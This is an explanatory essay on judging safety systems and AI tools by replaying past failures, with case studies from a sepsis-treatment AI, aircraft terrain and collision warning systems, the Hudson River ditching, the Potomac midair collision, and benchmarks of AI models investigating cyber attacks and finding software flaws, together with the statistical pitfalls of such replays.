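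The outcome was mostly disability three months after the stroke, which depends heavily on how bad the stroke was. A model that did not use the treatment as an input could explain 70% of the variation. Rhee subtracted each patient's expected disability from the actual result and made a similar correction for early deterioration. The AI's advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29), so there was no longer good evidence that it was better. The correction may also have removed some of the AI's real benefit, but Rhee estimates that it removed at most about 27% of that benefit, while the measured advantage fell by 75%.

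The original result had appeared very robust in a standard check for unrecorded influences. The check missed the problem because the bias came from severity, which was already recorded in the data, and entered through the measure of success.

In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) used a simulator of people with diabetes to test the effect of grouping data into fixed time blocks. Systems trained on data in regular blocks performed worse when decisions came at irregular times. The journal version, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, warns that the usual retrospective evaluation can't detect this weakness if its data are grouped the same way. A good score could then lead a hospital to start a trial too early.

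### From old records to the bedside

Researchers have also tested the AI Clinician on more than old records. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a trial listing, describes an earlier study, XP1, in which off-duty doctors looked at the AI's recommendations for patients in a modern British intensive care unit. The AI ran in "shadow mode", so its advice did not affect treatment. In XP2, the researchers planned to run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units.

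Shadow mode tests some things that old records can't. In the 2018 evaluation, for example, the AI had some laboratory results earlier than doctors would have received them. But shadow mode still doesn't show what the AI's treatment would have done, because the patient receives the doctor's treatment.

The registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists an observational study with 64 planned participants and gives no results. Such a study can show whether the software works on a ward and how doctors respond to it. To learn whether it saves lives, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to care with or without the AI's advice.

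If the replay was right, such a trial need not be large. Detecting a fall in mortality from 22% to 8%, with the same confidence and power as in the earlier calculations, takes about 80 patients in each group. Detecting a more believable fall, from 20% to 18%, would take about 4,800 in each.

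## Aviation accidents replayed with warning systems and crews

Aviation has the longest record of replays leading to legal requirements. In the early 1970s, American researchers studied controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. They found that a warning device could have prevented many of these accidents, and in 1974 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required large airliners to carry one.

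A drug acts on the patient directly, but a cockpit alert does nothing until a pilot responds. Anyone who replays an accident with a warning system therefore has to model the crew as well. The chance that the system prevents the accident is the product of three probabilities:

P(prevented) = P(alert in time) × P(crew responds correctly | alert in time) × P(response is enough | correct response)

Engineers can use the recorded flight path and the aircraft's performance to work out whether an alert would have come in time and whether a correct response would have prevented the accident. Whether the crew would have responded correctly depends on human behavior. Suppose the alert comes in time in 95% of accidents and a correct response always works. If only 70% of crews respond correctly, the system prevents about two-thirds of the accidents.

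None of the warning systems in these replays uses machine learning. Terrain-warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map. TCAS, which warns of other aircraft, calculates how soon two aircraft will be closest and compares that time with programmed thresholds, as the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains. Engineers used a computer to optimise the rules of its successor, ACAS X, but the aircraft carries the finished rules in a fixed table. The argument from a replay to a safety claim has the same premises for these systems as for AI systems, and the aviation industry has had decades to test them.

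### Terrain warnings and the rule of 2000

The original devices mainly measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so they could give very little warning of a mountain rising steeply ahead. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 with such a device hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after the warning came too late, and 159 people died. A newer type, the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), adds a stored terrain map, so it can detect high ground ahead.

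The FAA commissioned two studies of the new system from the Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre. Volpe's analysts reviewed terrain accidents from 1985 to 1995 and judged that the system could have prevented 95–100% of them, according to the rule the FAA later issued, *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000). One study covered 44 accidents on private and corporate flights, and the analysts judged that the system would have prevented 95% of them, or about 42. Even if all those judgements are right, with a sample of 44 the 95% confidence interval for the share prevented is about 85% to 99%.

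The analysts found that the new system would have given crews at least as much warning time as the old one. They added that crews with a continuous picture of the terrain could have responded well before any alert. Responding that early depends on the crew looking at the display and believing it. A figure of 95–100% can also be right only if almost no crews ignore a warning, misunderstand it or react slowly.

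The National Air Transportation Association, which represents charter companies, objected to the choice of cases. It complained that the FAA had never specifically reviewed accidents on charter flights and was using the record of private flights to justify the rule for them. This is a fair objection to the premise that the cases represent the harms that matter. *Estimating the Expected Effectiveness of Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning Systems* (2000), which appeared two weeks after the rule, used more suitable cases, all 15 terrain crashes on commuter and charter flights from 1983 to 1998. The researchers asked 26 experienced pilots to read a short account of each crash and estimate probabilities. Using probabilities allows for doubt about how a crew would have responded, but hindsight bias may have influenced the pilots, who knew that every flight had ended in a crash.

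The FAA exempted some flights on which the system would have been a nuisance or of little use. One operator of crop-spraying aircraft pointed out that his pilots worked within 50 feet of the ground, so the alarm would sound continuously.

NBAA (2026), the American association for business aviation, credits TAWS with a 98% fall in terrain accidents among airlines over the past two decades. This figure and Volpe's forecast measure different things, although they look remarkably close. Volpe's figure is the share of particular accidents that the system would have prevented, while the fall in airline accidents also includes the effects of better navigation, better training and other changes. The timing also fits poorly with crediting TAWS, because the rule gave American airlines until 2005 to fit the equipment. A fall that began around 2006 would mostly have come after they had done so, unless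 much of it happened in countries that were slower to adopt TAWS.

Business aircraft have done less well. From 2017 to 2025, terrain accidents involved 38 turbojet or turboprop aircraft and killed 114 people. NBAA is now surveying pilots about their compliance with terrain alerts, which is the middle term in the formula. To test Volpe's forecast properly, investigators would need to count terrain accidents per million flights among aircraft with a working system, and determine for each accident whether the system gave a warning and what the crew did.

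### Testing collision alerts on recorded and simulated encounters

TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory tells the crew that another aircraft is close, and they are trained to look for it but not to manoeuvre. A resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend, and they are trained to obey at once. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

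Engineers can test this logic on recorded radar tracks. A sensor at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, near Boston, has recorded resolution advisories and the tracks of the aircraft since 1994. Recordings show what pilots really do, but dangerous encounters are too rare to provide many cases. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, examines a fault in which TCAS reverses its instructions too late, or not at all, when one crew does the opposite of what it advised. It reports that one large European airline had two such events in about 423,000 flight hours.

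The researchers predicted one collision in Europe every four years, based on those two events and an estimate of how often such events end in a collision. Uncertainty in the event rate alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about one a year to one every 30 years.

Statistical encounter models supply the missing cases. A computer generates a million or more random encounters, with speeds, angles and manoeuvres in realistic proportions, and engineers run each one with and without TCAS. They can then repeat the same encounters with a different version of the software or slower pilots. A recorded track is harder to reuse this way because it already includes the crew's reaction to whatever alert they got.

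The usual measure is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. About one in ten of these would be an actual collision. Zeitlin and colleagues count the ones that TCAS prevents, the ones it induces, and the ones that happen with or without it. The risk ratio is the number of near mid-air collisions with TCAS divided by the number without it, so it includes the induced ones, which an accident replay would miss. The ratio covers only the kinds of encounter that the model's designers included.

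The table gives the risk ratio for three encounter models when both aircraft have TCAS. The last column gives the ratios with a proposed change to the software.

| Encounter model | Both crews respond | Only one responds | Only one responds, revised software |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Europe | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| International standard | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

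In all three models, TCAS prevents almost all near-collisions when both crews respond. The remaining risk rises at least fourfold if only one crew responds, though the size of the increase differs between models.

A crew that "responds" in these simulations starts to manoeuvre within five seconds and reaches the recommended rate of climb or descent. In the Boston recordings, most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly, and a relatively high percentage went the wrong way. We can estimate how this affects the benefit of TCAS by combining the European results. The table below assumes that the two crews behave independently and that TCAS has no effect if neither responds.

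| Share of crews who respond as modelled | Near-collisions remaining |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 90% | 7% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 50% | 37% |

Every row uses the same software. The comparison is only a rough guide because many of the Boston pilots were slow rather than unresponsive. But when both simulated crews took nine seconds to react and climbed or descended gently, TCAS induced near-collisions about 100 times as often as when both reacted promptly.

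### Two crews descending over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 approached each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev's collision avoidance system (TCAS) sounded a command to climb, and the Boeing's sounded a command to descend. An air traffic controller was telling the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

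Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, replayed the encounter in three simulations, using three sources of data and two analysis tools. From the simulations, the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, concluded that TCAS had issued its alerts as designed and that the aircraft would have passed at a safe vertical distance if both crews had followed its first instructions accurately.

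Whether TCAS would have prevented the Überlingen collision depends on how the crews are assumed to respond. Both aircraft had working TCAS, but only one crew followed its instructions. A replay in which both crews comply would count as a success for TCAS, even though the real collision happened with TCAS on board.

Eurocontrol also replayed the accident with CP112, a software change its analysts had developed before the collision. This version would have reversed its instructions, telling the Boeing to climb once the Tupolev was descending. The BFU adds that this would have worked only if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction. They had obeyed the first one, so this assumption is more plausible for them than for an average crew.

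The original version of TCAS didn't reverse its instructions because its calculations relied on its own aircraft complying, so the Tupolev's unit kept calculating for a climb that wasn't happening. CP112E, an improved version of the change, checks whether the aircraft is moving as instructed and, if it isn't, uses its actual movement in the calculations. It also removes a restriction that could block a reversal when the two aircraft were at almost the same height.

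This one replay would have been a poor basis for changing software on thousands of aircraft. The first version of CP112 could help in only about half of these conflicts, because only one of the two units has the authority to start a reversal. If the other aircraft's unit had had that authority at Überlingen, the replay would presumably also have ended in a collision. Learmount reported soon after the accident that Eurocontrol considered the existing software satisfactory.

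FlightGlobal describes eight other events of the same kind in Europe over five years in which only chance prevented a collision. In encounter-model simulations that concentrated on this kind of conflict, CP112E reduced near-collisions by 46%. The reduction was only 24% at the lowest altitudes, where alerts come so late that the software has little time to detect that a crew isn't complying.

The simulations also showed that if more than about 99% of crews obeyed their alerts, the change would cause slightly more near-collisions than it prevented. Zeitlin and colleagues considered such obedience unrealistic, given the monitoring results. Engineers who assumed that every crew would obey would have rejected an improvement. The change went into the next version of TCAS.

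### Auto GCAS, which doesn't wait for the pilot

Fighter aircraft now have a system that does not depend on the pilot's response. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS and a terrain map to predict the jet's path. If a crash is about to happen, it automatically pulls the aircraft up at the last instant, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

The case for the software came from past accidents. According to DefenceTalk, US Air Force F-16s had 34 ground collisions between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people. Mapes, who reviewed past fighter accidents, concluded that the software addressed more than three-quarters of the deaths and that each dollar spent on it would save $65 in aircraft. Air Combat Command credits that research with persuading the Air Force to approve the software.

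AFRL's forecast is higher than Volpe's central estimate for private aircraft. Its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that ground collisions account for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these, which implies that it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths.

Because the system doesn't wait for a pilot, the middle term of the formula is close to 1. The forecast then depends on whether the system's position data and map are accurate and how sharply the jet can pull up. Engineers can measure all of these in flight tests, but they can't measure in advance how a confused or exhausted pilot will react to an alarm.

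The difference between a warning and an automatic recovery is greatest when the pilot is unconscious. A hard turn can drain blood from a pilot's brain, and no alarm will help someone who has passed out. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who passed out and was saved by the automatic system. Replaying that flight is unusually simple because an unconscious pilot doesn't react with or without the system.

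Acting at the last instant leaves little margin for an error in the jet's height. A system that acted earlier would have more margin but would also interrupt pilots flying low on purpose.

The laboratory counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. This is strong evidence that the system saves lives, but it doesn't confirm the 98% figure, because the counts leave out any jet that hit the ground despite having the system. Even if there were no such crashes, 12 successes in 12 attempts would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%.

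Counting a save also involves a small replay, because somebody has to judge that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgment is easy when the pilot was unconscious, but less certain when a distracted pilot might have looked up a second later.

### Thirty-five seconds on Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. NTSB investigators later tested whether the aircraft could have reached a runway.

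In April 2009, pilots flew the emergency in simulators at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. The investigators set the simulators to match the wind, temperature, weight and flight path as closely as they could. They discarded five of 20 attempts to reach an airport because of bad data or simulator faults. In the other 15, the pilots turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed.

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
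|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, New Jersey | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 (53%) |

The investigators had fully briefed the pilots beforehand, so the pilots didn't need time to work out what had happened or decide what to do. To account for that time, the investigators ran one more attempt to reach LaGuardia with a 35-second delay before the turn, and it failed.

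One failed attempt is weak evidence, but a simple calculation supports the result. According to the airline's checklist, the aircraft descends at an average of 1,600 feet a minute in a glide and travels up to 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height lost. In 35 seconds, it would therefore lose about 930 feet and travel up to 2.3 miles away from LaGuardia, then have to cover that distance again from a lower height. A later calculation with flight-planning software put the time limit for turning back and reaching LaGuardia at about 16 seconds after the bird strike.

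Software can produce such a plan in less than a second, but an AI would first have to establish that the engines would not regain thrust. The left engine still appeared to be running at reduced power, and the crew spent some of their time trying to restart the engines. A system that turned back whenever thrust dropped would probably make some needless emergency turns on other flights.

Even when they turned at once, well-briefed pilots failed to reach the runway in seven of the 15 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 27% to 79%. A failure on the real flight would have put the aircraft down in a crowded city. The captain told investigators that a return to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice". The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the NTSB's conclusion that landing on the river gave the best chance of survival.

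The score therefore depends on what counts as success. The crew kept everyone alive, so by that standard they succeeded and the case should not be in a set of human failures. They failed if success means reaching a runway, which a system that turned back immediately would have had roughly an even chance of doing.

### The warnings that might have come over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Aircraft in busy American airspace generally have to broadcast their position, a function called ADS-B Out, but they don't have to carry ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's positions and can show them to the crew.

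The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) uses recorded traffic data to calculate when ADS-B In would have alerted each crew.

| Seconds before the collision | Alert | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Jet: traffic ahead, low, three miles, descending | Simulated |
| 48 | Helicopter: traffic ahead, two miles, 500 feet above | Simulated |
| 35 | Jet: traffic ahead, low, two miles | Simulated |
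| 19 | Jet: "Traffic, traffic" from TCAS | Real |

The simulated alerts came much earlier and would have shown the crew where to look. But the investigators calculated only the timing of the alerts, not how either crew would have responded.

The helicopter's pilots, for example, already had tablets that could have displayed the 48-second alert, but having them made no difference. The pilots couldn't have heard the alert because the tablets weren't connected to their helmets, and other pilots in the unit said that low flying on these routes was too demanding for them to watch a tablet. The NTSB concluded that the crew were probably not using their tablets to look for traffic.

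Investigators also watched two airline crews fly the jet's approach in a simulator, with the TCAS advisory coming at about the same place as in the accident. They had told the crews to spend five seconds looking for traffic after the advisory. One captain looked to the right because he knew about the accident, and said he would otherwise have looked both ways. The other began looking, then found that the aircraft was too high and abandoned the landing. Both pilots in his crew rated their workload at 7 out of 10, a level they couldn't tolerate. He said the gusts on the night of the accident would have made the flying much harder.

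We can't estimate a response rate from two crews who knew what was coming. These tests also used the late TCAS alert instead of the one at 59 seconds. A better test would give the earlier alert, without notice, to a few dozen crews who didn't know which accident they were replaying.

Lincoln Laboratory's simulations assumed that pilots would ignore traffic advisories and obey every resolution advisory after five seconds (three for a follow-up instruction). The researchers ran each version of the encounter at least 100 times with different errors in the aircraft's measured positions, which accounts for uncertainty in the reconstruction.

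| Change | Fall in the risk of a near-collision |
|---|---|
| Existing TCAS, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa (for airliners), with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | more than 90% |
| ACAS Xr (for helicopters, still in development), on the helicopter only | more than 50% |

Most of the benefit in the first two rows comes from changing the height limit. TCAS gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent, and the jet was already below that height. Wagner (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that ACAS Xa has the same limit, so without a change it would only have given its traffic advisory about eight seconds sooner.

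Designers set the limit to reduce nuisance alerts close to the ground, and replaying one collision can't show how many more nuisance alerts a lower limit would cause. TCAS already issued about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport, and an unnecessary one could make a crew abandon a safe landing. The NTSB recommended that, before requiring a lower limit, the FAA study whether the change would be safe. The FAA could start that study with the 348 occasions between 2018 and early 2025 on which a helicopter on one of two local routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane, and add a large sample of ordinary landings.

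Politicians and officials cited the 59-second figure in the debate over whether to require ADS-B In. The NTSB's report says that better traffic information "could have enabled" the jet's crew to act sooner. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, went further and said that the crew would have been able to avert the collision. Senator Ted Cruz said that with the warnings, "67 people would still be alive today", according to KEYT. The simulation doesn't establish whether he is right.

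In a letter to lawmakers published that February (NTSB, 2026), the board opposed the ALERT Act, a rival bill, partly because it would not have required ADS-B In as widely as the board wanted. In the letter, the board made the more limited claim that the technology would have given both crews more time and help in finding each other.

The NTSB has found that ADS-B In would have helped pilots notice traffic in many collisions besides the one over the Potomac. It had recommended ADS-B In for some air tour flights after two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019. In November 2024, two months before the Potomac collision, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate and that it would not add to them.

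In November 2026, Cruz announced a deal on his stalled bill, the ROTOR Act (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, 2026). On 7 December, negotiators from four congressional committees agreed on the final text, which requires ADS-B In (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The deadline is 2031 (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). Operators of aircraft that already have ADS-B In could supply the missing response rate before then by recording how often crews who get an alert find the other aircraft in time.

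## Past cyber attacks replayed against AI defenders

Two facts make a good result in a replay of a cyber attack harder to interpret. An attacker, unlike the terrain in an airliner crash, can respond to a better defence by trying something else. Past attacks are also widely described on the internet, where AI developers collect much of their training data, so the AI may have learned about them in training.

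Researchers replay two kinds of human failure in this field. In the first, an attacker got into a network and left traces in its logs, and researchers give an AI the logs to see whether it can work out what happened. In the second, programmers overlooked a flaw in their software for years, and researchers test whether an AI finds it when given the code.

### Investigating an attack from its logs

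Companies rarely publish the logs of a real break-in, so researchers usually restage the attack. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Microsoft, carried out eight attacks on the network of Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used to demonstrate security products. They modelled each attack on a real one, such as a ransomware campaign from 2021. The resulting 57 tables of logs mix traces of the attacks with simulated everyday activity.

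The AI works as an agent, so it chooses its own next step. It receives an alert and a question about something further along the attack, such as which account was involved, and can query the logs up to 25 times. A correct answer earns 1 point. If the answer is wrong, the AI can still earn 0.4 points for identifying the last link before the solution, 0.16 for the link before that, and so on.

On 589 test questions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606. Because the average includes partial credit, the model may have answered fewer than 61% of the questions correctly. No analyst had failed at these questions, so the scores can rank AI models but can't show that any of them would do better than people.

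The score also depends on what else is in the logs. GPT-4o, an older model, averaged 0.26 with the full set of tables but 0.46 when the researchers kept only the tables of security alerts. A reconstruction with too little ordinary activity would therefore make the AI look much better than it is.

Real companies also delete old logs or keep only a sample. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) rebuilt 56 attacks from published reports and varied which logs were available, producing 370 cases. On average, eleven AI models found enough evidence for 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the logs could reveal, but cited enough in their final reports for only 25.0%.

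### Finding flaws that people had missed

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 188 open-source projects and that programmers have since fixed. The AI gets the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and has to demonstrate that the flaw is there. The researchers test its answer on the versions of the program from before and after the fix.

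The best result in the paper was 22%, by GPT-5 on a random sample of 300 cases. Scores have risen quickly since then, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reaching 83.1%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. However, the description helps the AI a lot. GPT-4.1 succeeded in about 9% of cases with it and 3.5% without it.

AI systems have also found old flaws that nobody had reported. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of them, nearly all without human steering. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In January 2026, a system from the start-up AISLE found all 12 newly announced flaws in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. People chose the targets but did not search for the flaws, according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*.

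Three of the OpenSSL flaws dated from 1998 to 2000. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), experts had audited this code for over two decades, and automated tests had run on it for millions of processor-hours. Another human audit would probably have missed these flaws too, so the rerun baseline is low and the AI deserves most of the credit for finding them.

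But "12 of 12" is the AI's share of the flaws that somebody found. It doesn't show how many flaws remain in OpenSSL or how many of the AI's reports were false. People also need time to check reports. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a researcher who has hundreds of other potential Linux flaws waiting for someone to review.

CyberGym allows a rare comparison between a replay and a search of current software. Two models searched 431 projects for unknown flaws. GPT-5, which had scored 22% on the old flaws, found 22 new ones, and GPT-4.1, which had scored about 9%, found 7. The model that did better in the replay also did better in the search, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence that this holds generally.

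### When the AI may remember the answer

An AI that seems to find a flaw from 2019 may be recalling the flaw's entry in a public catalogue. This is leakage, which happens when information about how a past event ended reaches the AI before the replay. Designers can also cause leakage, for example by reading about a famous breach and writing a rule that would have caught it.

Security researchers had this problem before language models became common. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two published detectors of malicious Android apps on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. It measured each detector's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious apps it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

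| How the researchers divided the apps | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test apps from the same mix of dates | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malicious apps come in families of close relatives. If the dates are mixed, a detector can learn from one member of a family and then recognise its relatives in the test, even if the whole family appeared only in 2016. A detector in use in 2014 could not have done this. The lower scores also reflect real changes in malicious software, which any detector in use has to cope with. Retraining doesn't always solve the problem, according to an extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024).

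Leakage is a common risk in research on language models too. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and judged that 47 had or were likely to have leakage. To measure its effect, they trained a small model to detect flaws and included 20% of the test cases in its training data. This raised its F1 score by between 0.08 and 0.11.

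Several tests of whether larger models rely on memory have found little evidence that they do. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of programmers' notes or pieces of code from a well-known collection of flaws, and none could complete any of them. But this test could miss some memorization, because a model could remember that a function was unsafe without being able to recite its code.

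*CheckerBench* (2026) tests memory more directly. Its tasks ask AI agents to write programs that check code for a known type of flaw. When the researchers reworded the tasks and disguised telltale names, the share of cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the exact catalogued flaw fell from 10% to 1%, but its success rate fell by only 3 percentage points. The model seems to have relied on memory for only a small part of its score.

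Wang and colleagues compared CyberGym flaws from before and after each model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end.

| Model | Success on earlier flaws | Success on later flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but there were few later flaws. GPT-4.1's true success rate on them could be between about 3% and 11%, so memory could account for anything from none to most of its score on earlier flaws.

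Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, also found no advantage from leakage when they compared Linux flaws from before 2025 with later ones. But the best model they tested was right only 52.1% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%, so leakage can't have inflated the scores much.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the model of that name, reports the largest gap. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of older flaws but 39% on 20 flaws from June to August 2026. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the older flaws and 5.5% on the new ones, or 11.5% with looser limits on the test. These tests measure skill at attacking, but leakage would affect a defender's test in the same way.

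OpenAI made the newer test because it was concerned that the models had already seen the older flaws. It warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so earlier exposure may explain only part of the gap. Whatever the cause, the two models looked much closer on the older flaws than on the new ones.

### Testing only on later events

The most reliable remedy is to test an AI only on events from after its training cutoff. Evertz and colleagues recommend this, and *JavaVulBench* (2026) does it by separating the flaws each model might have memorised from those the model could not have seen.

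*Sifting the Noise* (2026) used AI agents to weed out false alarms from programs that scan code for flaws. The result held up in a repeat test on five projects with flaws from 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff, where the agent had an F1 score of 95.5%.

Researchers soon run out of events that happened after a model's training cutoff. Only 3 of CheckerBench's 300 tasks involve flaws published after the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Every new model has a later cutoff, so researchers have to keep collecting cases, but the serious breaches they most want to replay may happen only a few times a year.

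The publication date can also be misleading, since the corrected code may have been public before the flaw entered a catalogue. *MobileCybench* (2026) points out that an AI with web access can look up the answer. In one of its tests, an agent triggered a flaw that became public over two years before the model's cutoff.

Restaging an old attack on a new network avoids some of these problems. A model can't recall a fictional ski company's account numbers from a 2021 news story, but it might remember how the real attackers proceeded and use that to decide where to look next. Wu and colleagues considered leakage unlikely because their benchmark was new, but that argument gets weaker the longer the benchmark is public.

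### Ten real attacks among ten million events

A replay of nothing but the attack leaves out false alarms, just as a set of missed cancers does. Suppose a network records 10 million events a day, such as logins and file downloads, and 10 of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

real alarms = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

false alarms = 0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000

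Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, the false ones take 833 hours a day, enough work for more than 100 people on eight-hour shifts. The same detector would score 99% in a replay that included only the attack.

| Harmless events that the detector flags | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
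| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 50% |

Improving detection from 99% to 100% would add only one real alarm every ten days, so most of the possible improvement is in reducing false alarms.

Real security teams have a similar problem. They receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction are real break-ins, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). Estimates of the share of false alerts vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025) cites studies that put it near 99% and industry reports that put it at 40 to 45%.

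Many developers therefore use AI to sort alerts that another system has already raised. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested this on two sets of alerts, which together contained 55 real alerts and 80 false ones. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), human analysts typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. The table applies these results to the 10 real alarms and 10,000 false ones in the example.

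| Who sorts the alarms | Real alarms kept, out of 10 | False alarms kept, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 8.5 to 9 | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.8 | about 900 |
| GPT-5 | 9.5 | none in the test, but up to about 370 |

GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 80 false alarms, but with so few, its true error rate could still be as high as 3.7%, which is the rate behind the figure of 370. The comparison with people is rough because the figures come from different sets of alerts. Going by these figures, both models would help a great deal, but a team could still have hundreds of false alarms a day even if its model did almost perfectly in testing.

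Harmless events are much easier to collect here than in aviation. By the rule of three, about 3 million harmless events without a false alarm would show that a detector flags fewer than one in a million, and the network in the example records that many in seven hours. A longer recording would be better, since events on one morning resemble each other and backups or software updates may happen only once a month. Someone also has to check the recording for unnoticed attacks.

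### The alert that waited 58 hours

Detecting an attack doesn't help if nobody responds. On 22 March 2023, an employee of Capita, a British outsourcing company, unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Capita's security system raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes. The company aimed to respond within an hour but took 58 hours to quarantine the device. By then the attacker had spread to other systems, and a week later copied nearly a terabyte of data. The breach exposed the personal information of 6.6 million people.

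This account comes from *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO found that the security team was understaffed and had missed its response targets for at least six months. Inside Privacy's *ICO fines Capita 14 million over 2023 data breach* reports that Capita apparently had one analyst on each shift, and that the alert was not properly classified or passed on.

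If researchers replayed the Capita attack and an AI flagged the file after nine minutes, the AI would get full marks for detection, even though Capita had an alert at ten minutes. A more useful replay would give the AI everything that reached the analyst that day and check whether it ranked this alert first. Even then, the researchers would have to assume that the analyst would act on it.

The AI could quarantine the device itself, which would remove the wait. But a detector that raised 10,000 false alarms a day could then cut off thousands of healthy machines. *OpenSec* (2026) warns that a model can classify 94% of alerts correctly and still take action on 97% of them. Researchers therefore need to score the AI's actions as well as its conclusions.

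An AI that found weaknesses earlier might not have protected Capita either. The regulator says that people had already reported the weakness in the company's administrator accounts at least three times and nobody had fixed it.

### Attackers who change course

Attackers try to find out what a defence can detect and then avoid it, but the attacker in an old log never faced the AI. This is a serious problem for the fifth premise, that other people would have behaved as modelled.

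In an invented example, researchers replay 100 past break-ins and the AI stops 90. But 60 of the 90 attackers it stopped would have tried another way in, and 30 of those would have succeeded. With the 10 that the AI missed, that makes 40 break-ins, so the real reduction is 60% rather than 90%. An attacker who knows about the AI will switch methods only if it seems worthwhile, so the replay's 90% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

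Defenders can reply that the forced change costs the attacker something. The other 30 attackers in the example gave up. For a criminal who wants money, an attack is worth trying only if

chance of success × value of the target > cost of the attack

If an attack costs £10,000 and works half the time, any target worth more than £20,000 is worth attacking. If the AI cuts the chance of success to 10%, the target has to be worth more than £100,000, so many small companies are no longer worth attacking. This is less of a deterrent to a government's spies, who may want one particular target at almost any price.

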